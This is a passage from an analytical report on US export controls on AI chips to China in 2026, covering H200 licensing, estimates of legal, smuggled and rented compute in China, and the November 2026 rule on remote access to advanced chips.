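| Nvidia sold | $2.4 billion worth, or about 90,000 at $27,000 each | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | CBS News |
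| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 | Reuters |

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD (The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*). All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it says have ties to the Chinese military. McGuire called it "astonishing" that such companies accounted for more than 30 per cent of the total (quoted in Outlook India). The rule bars military users, but it uses the Bureau's own definition rather than the Pentagon's list, and the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after officials had approved their licences (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026, citing Bloomberg Law).

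Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists some of the approvals by seller, including about 225,000 AMD chips for three buyers. The cap would allow that many only if AMD had already shipped at least 450,000 of the same model to American customers. The records mark the orders on Mathur's list as "not shipped".

For months no H200s arrived. In July Kessler told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India. In early November a Reuters report, which CNA carried as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, described the stockpile in Hong Kong. A source said that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. That fits Nvidia's sales figure of $2.4 billion fairly well, although the figure covers all its licensed Hopper chips and may include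 some H20s.

The stockpile is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia said it had sold to China in the quarter. If AMD's share of the approvals was at least 225,000 chips, the stockpile would also include almost every chip Nvidia had been cleared to sell by May. Nvidia may not count a chip as sold until the buyer can take delivery, or it may have won more licences after May. The 600,000 figure, which comes from two unnamed people, may also be too high. There is much better evidence for the sale of about 90,000 chips than for a stockpile of that size.

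On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and expected to sell none there in the next quarter. She gave no reason. Huang had resigned five days earlier in a scandal that also drew attention to Nvidia's business in China, but he was back by the end of the month, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. An analyst quoted by CBS News thought that Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators. Slow approvals in Beijing would have been enough reason to stop, since Nvidia had plenty of other customers for any chips TSMC could make for it.

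### Why Beijing kept most of them out

Beijing had already told its companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips in September 2025, a month after Washington began licensing the H20. It was more selective with the H200. In July 2026, CNA relayed a report by The Information that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited quantities for training models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted the companies to prioritise Chinese processors for running the models.

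The June article from Brookings compares this to the way China treated foreign payment cards. For years it kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market, knowing that shops would have worse card services, until its own network, UnionPay, was as good as theirs. Chinese officials similarly seem to accept somewhat weaker AI models now in return for a strong chip industry later. They also had reason to worry that Chinese companies that built their systems around the H200 could suddenly lose their supply, because Washington had already reversed itself twice on the H20.

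Not all Chinese companies were this patient. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a "buy" camp in China's own debate, which holds that the country will fall badly behind without the best foreign chips. Judging by prices, many companies agreed. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier, and the Chinese government was now one of the things keeping the price up. CNA reports that small quantities of the chips were getting in through intermediaries.

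This weakens the claim that licensed sales would keep China dependent. The Chinese government would have to accept that dependence, and American officials had been fairly open about the plan. By 13 January, Sacks himself was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing American strategy, according to a headline in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). ITIF's point is also much weaker. If Beijing shuts Nvidia out even when Washington offers to sell, Huawei's market is protected with or without the American ban, and lifting the ban will not take much revenue from Huawei.

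Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of H20s in 2024, and Beijing might have let that trade continue if Washington hadn't cut it off in April 2025. A supporter of sales could therefore argue that the offer came too late. Even so, managed sale lets American officials refuse the next licence whenever they like. That power makes the policy acceptable in Washington, but it also makes the chips hard to rely on for anyone in Beijing planning ten years ahead. A promise of steady supply would be more attractive to China, but it would give up most of the control that the policy was supposed to keep.

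Brookings overstated American companies' loss of the Chinese AI chip market when it concluded in June that they had "exactly zero market share" and would not return. Nvidia made $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the next few months. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. These cards are weaker and comply with the export rules. If Beijing allows the orders, Chinese companies will still be using a great deal of American hardware.

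The episode also undermines a simple version of the case for denial, in which American rules determine how much compute China gets. Forecasts that America's lead would shrink almost to nothing depended on China receiving millions of H200s. Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October, when deliveries picked up, were less than a twentieth of the two million that the Institute for Progress expected. Supporters of managed sale were right that it would do the United States little harm in 2026, but mainly because so few chips were sold, which they had not expected.

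Supporters of denial can fairly reply that this left an American security policy dependent on Beijing's choices. A ban, even a leaky one, does not need China's cooperation. Under the licences, China could take the chips it found most useful, those for training its best models, and leave the rest of the market to Huawei. If the report from Hong Kong is right, China may also be able to change its mind. The chips there have already left the United States, whose export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Nvidia can keep them in the warehouse or take them back if it still owns them, but if the buyers own them, Beijing alone may decide when they cross the border.

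## How much compute reaches China

The first test of the controls is whether they leave China with less compute. Testing this requires counting legal imports, chips designed in China, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. No government publishes such a count, so researchers estimate the total from company accounts, court papers, press reports and customs records. The evidence is fairly good for legal purchases and poor for smuggled and rented chips.

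### Legal imports and Chinese chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Epoch AI divides chipmakers' sales among the buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and its own survey of large data centres. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which Chinese companies owned a little over a million and Google alone owned about five million. The Chinese figure covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and leaves out any that Chinese companies smuggle or rent.

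In *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (ChinaTalk, April 2026), Aqib Zakaria tried to count the compute from all four channels. He estimates that China bought nearly 200,000 A100s before the first controls, about 240,000 A800s and H800s in the year after them, and 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. With a small number of AMD chips, legal imports come to about 460,000 H100-equivalents. The range is narrow, from 395,000 to 570,000, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales.

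The H20s make up nearly half of this total, at about 224,000 H100-equivalents. Measured by memory speed, which often matters more for answering users' questions, they equal about 1.8 million H100s.

Zakaria puts the compute from chips designed in China at 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of these, from 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. Nine smaller designers account for the rest, led by Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head with about 70,000. The sales figures are reasonably reliable, but outsiders have not confirmed that the chips run as fast as their makers claim. Developers have also been slow to train on them. According to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026), only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had used Chinese chips for training.

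Many of the chips counted as Chinese may also contain silicon made in Taiwan. Each 910C has two processor dies, so Huawei needed about 1.9 million dies for the chips in this count, fewer than it had obtained from TSMC through another company. Some of the computing power in the domestic column reached China because an export control failed, so the column is a poor measure of what Chinese factories can do. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

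### Smuggled chips

The smuggling estimate that Feith gave the Senate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The estimate has a middle value of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle value is about a third of the compute inside China, or somewhat under a quarter if the total includes rented chips.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling at two points: where chips leave the legal supply chain and where they are sold in China. For the first estimate, it listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this number because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of all smuggling has come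 to light, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. The central guess implies four smuggled chips for every known one, and the low end of the range implies ten. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters from the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times had each found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Following an earlier CNAS study, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers that year, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The geometric means of the endpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, which gives about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total for 2024 to about 144,000. It ran this calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range,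 extended it to 2025, and got a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the whole period.

The final figure blends the methods but gives more weight to the first, because indictments contain specific quantities. But two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the list that method uses. American prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers, equal to about 141,000 H100s, to a company that was sending them on to China. The indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth arrived. In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents. The American authorities have since confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six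 Months of AI Lead*. Epoch AI treats both cases as allegations. It assumes that at least half of the Supermicro servers reached China, and allows for the possibility that none of the Megaspeed chips did.

If both allegations turned out to be largely false, the estimate would fall a long way. But investigators keep finding more diverted chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, says its own count is almost certainly too low, because it covers only six months of government records and only the chips those records mention.

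CNAS estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. Both figures are well inside Epoch AI's interval, but the three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled half of its study on CNAS's work. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment became public.

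Customs records provide a more independent check. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the trade in servers between the two countries, a study it summarises in *Geopolitics of AI*. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so an importer there has much less reason to hide them than an exporter in Malaysia. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, and that counts only servers from Malaysia.

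However, two countries' trade records rarely match exactly. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries usually record their first destination, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can appear in one set of figures and not the other. Some of the servers also may not have contained controlled chips. Epoch AI describes the pattern only as consistent with smuggling.

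Smuggling seems to have grown quickly, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimates. The number of chips rose much less, from 169,000 to 280,000, and the rest of the increase came from smugglers switching to Blackwell chips. Chinese companies have built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, but Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* quotes people in the industry as saying that these fall far short of what developers need for training. Nvidia will not repair smuggled chips, which makes large clusters harder to keep running.

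### Rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad that it could not legally buy. Cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies, and none would tell it.

ChinaTalk added up the overseas clusters that it knew Chinese companies were using, chiefly one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. It gave each cluster a range of possible sizes, then scaled up the total to allow for unreported clusters. The estimate came to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This made renting the largest of the four channels and the most uncertain.

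King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the 670,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese firms rent according to press reports and company statements. For the upper bound, she started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022 and removed those that went to China or to companies that don't rent out chips, which left 16 million. She then subtracted what the leading American developers use and sorted through the smaller buyers, which left about nine million. This figure covers all the compute available for anyone to rent, so it doesn't estimate China's share. King thinks the true amount is probably close to 670,000, if the reports are accurate.

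Rented capacity then grew fast in 2026. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data that sites with probably Chinese tenants in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October. Three sites in Johor held roughly 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, but the Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without approving or refusing them.

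The Institute for Progress projected that Chinese companies would rent one million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which cites the South China Morning Post. It expected China's total compute to rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million over the same period, increasing the rented share from nearly a quarter to about a third. The projection predates the November rule, which introduced an American licence requirement for most of this renting.

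Other estimates of the rented share in late 2026 range from a fifth to 30 per cent. The lower figure comes from ChinaTalk's latest model, and the higher from a lead analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, cited in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. ChinaTalk's figure in April was over a third. Chinese firms were renting more than before, so the share can only have fallen because ChinaTalk now thinks China has far more compute in total.

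Rented chips probably matter more for training than their share suggests. In April ChinaTalk doubted that developers could use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and a distant data centre. A reader objected that this delay should hardly affect training, and he was probably right, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another. By November ChinaTalk counted rented clusters as a third of the compute that China could use for its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. It cited an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that developers had used Blackwell chips for six leading Chinese models. Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle those chips.

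### The total

| What it counts | Source | Up to | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2025 | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese chips | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2025 | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | Epoch AI, April 2026 | End of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Smuggled chips | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | End of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
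| Rented chips | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Early 2026 | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Rented chips | King, May 2026 | Early 2026 | 670,000 | 670,000 to 9 million |
| Rented chips | Institute for Progress, in ServerNews | 2026 | 1 million | Not given |
| All channels | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Early 2026 | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |
| All channels | Institute for Progress, in ServerNews | 2026 | 4.6 million | Not given |

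ChinaTalk gives a 90 per cent interval for the total, calculated by adding the four low figures for the lower bound and the four high figures for the upper bound. This would be correct only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. Errors in counting Huawei's chips have little to do with errors in counting smuggled ones, so some would probably cancel out, and the true interval should be narrower.

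A day later, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, under the same title, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. It starts from the work China's chips do. Corvino calculates that running AI models for all their users takes 237,000 H100-equivalents working around the clock. Installed chips are busy only about 55 per cent of the time, so China needs about 431,000. Training requires another 128,000, bringing the total to roughly 558,000. He bases the training figure on DeepSeek's published figures for one model, which he raises by half in case DeepSeek understated them and extends to some 20 developers. He then assumes that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because many are in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

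Corvino's article gives Zakaria's total as 2.7 million, slightly less than the published 2.8 million, and says that neither knew the other's number beforehand. But the match only weakly supports either estimate. Corvino's answer assumes that 20 per cent of chips work, and it falls to 1.9 million at 30 per cent and doubles to 5.6 million at 10 per cent.

His last step also seems to count idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are installed but idle. If a fifth of all chips are in use at any moment, only the chips in use should be divided by 0.2. There are 237,000 of these for users and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training, which gives a total of about 1.4 million chips. Corvino acknowledges that both men could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

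A Chinese government speech, which one of Zakaria's readers pointed out, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The total equals about 1.6 million H100s if the speaker meant 16-bit operations, but only about 800,000 if the speaker meant 8-bit operations. Zakaria's figures for chips inside China, excluding rented ones, add up to 1.8 million.

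By Zakaria's figures, Chinese companies got more than half of the compute they were using from smuggling and renting. The controls banned smuggling but did not yet cover most renting. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites the Institute for Progress, which attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to renting and a further fifth to smuggling, a little less than half in total.

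China's share of the world total is still small. Zakaria's figure of 2.8 million is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, and his highest figure, 4.8 million, would be 24 per cent. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, mainly from customs records, that since 2022 about 72 per cent of all AI compute had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. For training alone, the Institute for Progress puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to one. These figures vary because some count chips by owner, some by location and some by use, but none puts China close to the United States.

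### What China gained in 2026

Erich Grunewald, who helped produce the CNAS smuggling estimate, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents of compute in 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. A B300 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so his forecast equals about 800,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 375,000 to 1.5 million. The campus Oracle is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, will hold nearly as much compute as his central forecast.

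Grunewald expected about 60 per cent of the new compute (480,000 H100-equivalents) to be legal H200s and 25 per cent (200,000) to be Huawei chips made in China. The remaining 15 per cent (120,000) would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips that foreign factories had made for front companies. This last figure is what remains of the 800,000 total after subtracting the other two.

Judging by Nvidia's sales, Chinese buyers received about 90,000 H200s by the end of October, less than a fifth of the number Grunewald expected. The table shows a recalculation of his forecast, in thousands of H100-equivalents.

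| | Legal H200s | Huawei chips made in China | Smuggled and front-company chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald's forecast | 480 | 200 | 120 | 800 |
| No H200s | 0 | 200 | 120 | 320 |
| 90,000 H200s | 90 | 200 | 120 | 410 |
| 90,000 H200s, more smuggling | 90 | 200 | 260 | 550 |
| 90,000 H200s, smuggling as in 2025 | 90 | 200 | 480 | 770 |

China's gain in compute falls below the bottom of Grunewald's range if it gets no H200s, and is about half of his forecast if it gets 90,000. But if smugglers bring in as much in 2026 as Epoch AI thinks they did in 2025, the total rises almost to his forecast again. The uncertainty about smuggling is therefore nearly as large as the effect of keeping out the H200s.

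His figure for smuggling looks low. One reason to expect smuggling to fall was that companies would be able to buy H200s legally, but the H200s stayed in Hong Kong. The 260,000 in the fourth row comes from comparing the Institute for Progress's estimate for 2026, a fifth of 4.6 million, with Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025. This figure is rough because the two groups may count differently.

The Institute for Progress has also used a much higher number. In its scenarios, smugglers take 4 per cent of the chips that American designers planned to make in 2026, or 276,000 chips according to Expansión. That implies a planned output of 6.9 million chips. This is too low to be in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI estimates that Google's chips alone came to two million H100-equivalents in one quarter. The institute was probably counting in B300s, in which case the smuggled chips would amount to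 about 690,000 H100-equivalents, nearly six times Grunewald's figure. However, the institute assumed the 4 per cent share for its scenarios and did not measure it. The crackdown that began in March 2026 and the steep rise in Chinese prices afterwards make such a large flow less likely.

Grunewald left out rented chips because the companies that use them don't own them. He noted that ByteDance's largest cluster with Oracle might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents (625,000 H100-equivalents) by the summer of 2026. That cluster alone could have given ByteDance almost as much new compute as he expected all of China to acquire.

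### How much China would have had without the controls

The first test also requires an estimate of what China would have bought without export controls. China accounted for 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2021. If Chinese companies had held the same share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, they would have had about 5.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimates that they had 2.8 million, including rented compute, which would mean the controls reduced their compute by nearly half.

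Assuming that China would have kept its 2021 share of Nvidia's revenue probably overstates the effect of the controls. Nvidia's revenue that year included many graphics cards for video games, and American spending on AI has since risen so fast that China's share would probably have fallen without the controls. If it had halved to 13 per cent, China would have had 2.6 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than ChinaTalk's estimate of what it got. The chip counts are therefore consistent with the controls having had a large effect or none.

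Prices are better evidence that the controls had some effect, because some of the Chinese buyers who paid a premium would have bought more chips without it. The premium was modest in 2025 and several times larger by the end of 2026, so the loss of compute probably grew too, although Beijing caused much of the H200 shortage.

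## Whether a measure restricts supply or demand

When the United States bans sales of a chip to China, it cuts supply in the Chinese market, where companies find fewer for sale and pay more for them. The ban also cuts demand in the world market, because Nvidia, which makes the chip, loses customers.

Prices show whether a measure restricts supply or demand. The price of a good rises when sellers offer less of it and falls when buyers want less of it, so a ban should make chips more expensive in China and cheaper everywhere else. In the two-buyer example, the American price fell from $25,000 to $15,000. A similar pattern followed the November 2026 rule on renting, when B300s became slightly cheaper to rent in the United States and much harder to find in Shenzhen, although two weeks of prices are weak evidence.

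A ban on sales changes who gets the chips but does not directly affect TSMC's capacity to make them. It changes total production only if manufacturers respond to the lost orders.

### Capacity, allocation, price and use

Controls on chipmaking equipment do reduce chip production, since a Chinese factory without the right machines makes fewer chips. But ASML, which sells some of those machines, loses a customer, as Nvidia does. In general, a ban on selling China an input lowers demand for the input and lowers production of whatever Chinese firms would have made with it.

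In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on both chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Both limit how many AI chips Chinese firms can make, but the memory controls could increase chip production elsewhere sooner. Memory makers were sold out in 2026, so the memory that Huawei couldn't buy could go into another company's AI chips within months. A machine that a Chinese factory can't buy may go to a factory in another country, but the new owner may need years to build a clean room for it.

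Other measures leave the chips where they are and restrict what people do with them. These include limits on renting chips, checks on a data centre's customers, and limits on the size of training runs.

Beijing has also restricted the trade. In September 2025 it told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, which cut demand and affected Nvidia much as an American ban would. Withholding import approval for the H200 is harder to classify, but for Chinese buyers it restricted supply. The price of an H200 server in China tripled in a year, whereas it would have fallen if Chinese companies had lost interest in the chip.

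The table classifies the main measures. "Fixed" and "elastic" refer to the world supply of AI chips or, for the memory controls, of memory.

| Measure | Acts on | Effect if supply is fixed | Effect if supply is elastic | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chip sales to China (AI Overwatch Act) | Allocation | Other buyers get the chips | Makers produce fewer | Smuggling and renting |
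| Tracking of exported chips (Chip Security Act) | Allocation | Chips that smugglers would have taken go to other buyers | Makers lose the smugglers' orders and produce fewer | Owners disconnect or deceive the tracker |
| American buyers first (GAIN AI Act) | Allocation | Close to a ban while Americans want the chips | Almost none | American buyers lack power or space for more chips |
| Cap on licensed sales | Allocation | Chips above the cap go to other buyers | Makers produce fewer | Each model has its own cap |
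| Licences for six diversion-risk countries | Allocation | Buyers elsewhere and American-owned data centres get more chips | Makers produce fewer | Smugglers use a seventh country |
| 25 per cent charge | Price | Little, if Chinese buyers would pay far more | Little, for the same reason | Buyers simply pay it |
| Equipment controls (Match Act) | Capacity in China | World output falls | Foreign makers can replace the output but not sell it to China | Stockpiled tools and allied sales |
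| HBM controls | Capacity in China | Memory goes into other firms' AI chips | Memory makers produce less | Stockpiles, smuggling and Chinese memory |
| Limits on renting (November 2026 rule, Remote Access Security Act) | Use | Other customers rent the chips for less | Companies build fewer data centres | Front companies |
| Limits on training runs | Use | The chips do other work | Developers buy somewhat fewer chips | Hidden or divided runs |
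| Beijing's advice against Nvidia chips | Demand | Other buyers get the chips | Makers produce fewer | Companies buy anyway |

The predictions are the same for an American ban and for Beijing's advice, because an American company waiting for chips is affected the same way whichever government stopped the Chinese order. In March 2026, Nvidia moved its H200 capacity to Vera Rubin while Washington was allowing sales to China and Beijing was holding them up.

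### The rule of 19 November 2026

According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy, so legal demand shifted from China to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop this. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. Officials decide applications case by case.

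An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

National Law Review calculates that 223 B300s are enough to exceed the limit. Those chips equal only about 560 H100-equivalents, which count 8-bit operations. The limit is stricter for newer chips because TPP uses whichever bit length gives the highest result, which for the B300 is four bits.

For training, 758 H100s are very few. They would need almost four years to train the 400-billion-parameter model in the first section's example. Chinese companies have rented far more. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. In computing power, Tencent's chips come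 to 45 times the limit, and INF Tech's come to about seven times if they are B200s.

A provider can't avoid the limit by dividing one customer's chips among several buildings, because BIS adds up the chips at sites that share work over a network. A Chinese company might still rent 750 H100s from each of 20 unconnected providers. It could use those 15,000 chips to answer users' questions, but it would struggle to train one large model on them. The rule should therefore restrict training more than everyday use.

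The rule also applies to chips already installed. If an operator starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Providers that were already above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt. The cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Malaysia would presumably need a licence, unless ByteDance uses it only for recommendations.

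Under an exemption, a data centre can supply any amount of compute to a Chinese company for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, as online shops and video apps do. The provider may supply that compute only for this purpose, and the supplier of the chips must report the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale notes that systems which generate new content don't qualify. The exemption spares a large civilian business, but someone has to check that a cluster rented for video recommendations isn't also being used to train a chatbot.

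Sellers and data centres must do most of the checking. A company selling chips to a foreign data centre has to find out how the centre screens its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't say, BIS presumes that the seller knew about any forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The seller can't rely on the direct customer's nationality, because the rule also covers a non-Chinese company that rents the chips to train models for a Chinese one (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

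A separate part of the rule targets smuggling. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient's parent company is headquartered in the United States. In that case, the seller sends BIS monthly reports instead. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in South-East Asia, including Malaysia.

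Holland & Knight add the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among approved entities only. The American government had loosened its controls on the Emirates in July so that the Emirati government could get AI chips and other technology without a licence (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*).

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to use factories abroad, because foreign chipmakers now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. This limits the production capacity available to Chinese firms and addresses the kind of failure that let Huawei obtain nearly three million dies from TSMC. The rule also affects companies with no ties to China. Designers based in Israel can't qualify as "authorized", and Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for those without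 individual approval.

BIS may not have the legal power to do all of this. It previously told companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such services. The new rule partly avoids this problem by regulating the hardware and its purpose, but WilmerHale still doubts that existing law supports every part of it.

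BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule always required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of an overseas data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". Many companies had arranged their business on the understanding that no licence was required.

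The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take that as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about issuing the rule. If the officials who grant licences were reluctant to issue it, case-by-case review could turn out to be lenient.

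### Is renting out a chip the same as exporting it?

Tan wrote six months before the rule, when Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would redefine "exports" to include remote use. The argument for the change is that forbidding the sale of a chip makes little sense if the same customer can use it over the internet. Tan thinks this is harder to put into practice than it sounds. Customs officers can inspect a shipment, but a cloud provider may see only a shell company's account, with its location hidden. A customer can also split its work among several providers so that none sees all of it.

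Lawmakers also have to decide which customers and uses to restrict. Shutting out all foreign customers would cost American companies a lot of revenue. If the law applies only to Chinese customers, someone has to establish which customers are Chinese. If ordinary business use stays legal, providers have to distinguish AI training from film streaming and file storage. The November rule avoids much of this last problem by counting only advanced chips above a threshold, but the recommender exemption again requires providers to distinguish between uses.

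Several of Tan's objections would apply even to a perfectly enforced rule. The United States can suddenly cut off rented compute only once, so doing it early gives up a threat that might be more useful later. Renting also lets American intelligence agencies learn something about Chinese AI work, because surveillance law lets them collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. China may retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths. It makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need. The cost of checking customers could also lead data centres in South-East Asia to choose Chinese chips.

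Washington can't recall chips it has let Nvidia sell, but it can end a rental at short notice. Waiting to do so has a drawback, because a Chinese company keeps any model it trains before the rental ends. The intelligence benefit is hard to judge from outside, and Tan calls its value an open question.

Tan also suggests that individual renters may be too small to matter, since INF Tech's chips are enough to adapt a leading model but not to train a new one. That is hard to accept given Tencent's contract and ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia. The risk that data centres will switch to Chinese chips isn't urgent, because Chinese suppliers have few chips to export, as Tan acknowledges.

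Tan nevertheless concludes that the United States will eventually have to restrict cloud access if it wants to keep frontier AI from China. Tan recommends that BIS examine licence applications only for clusters larger than those needed to train frontier models. BIS chose a far lower limit, which makes evasion harder but gives the agency many more cases to review when, according to government auditors, it already struggles to police hardware exports.

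### The bills in Congress

The three bills that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to put into the defence package act on different things. The AI Overwatch Act concerns allocation. According to Eastland, it would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The White House added provisions against remote access to the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

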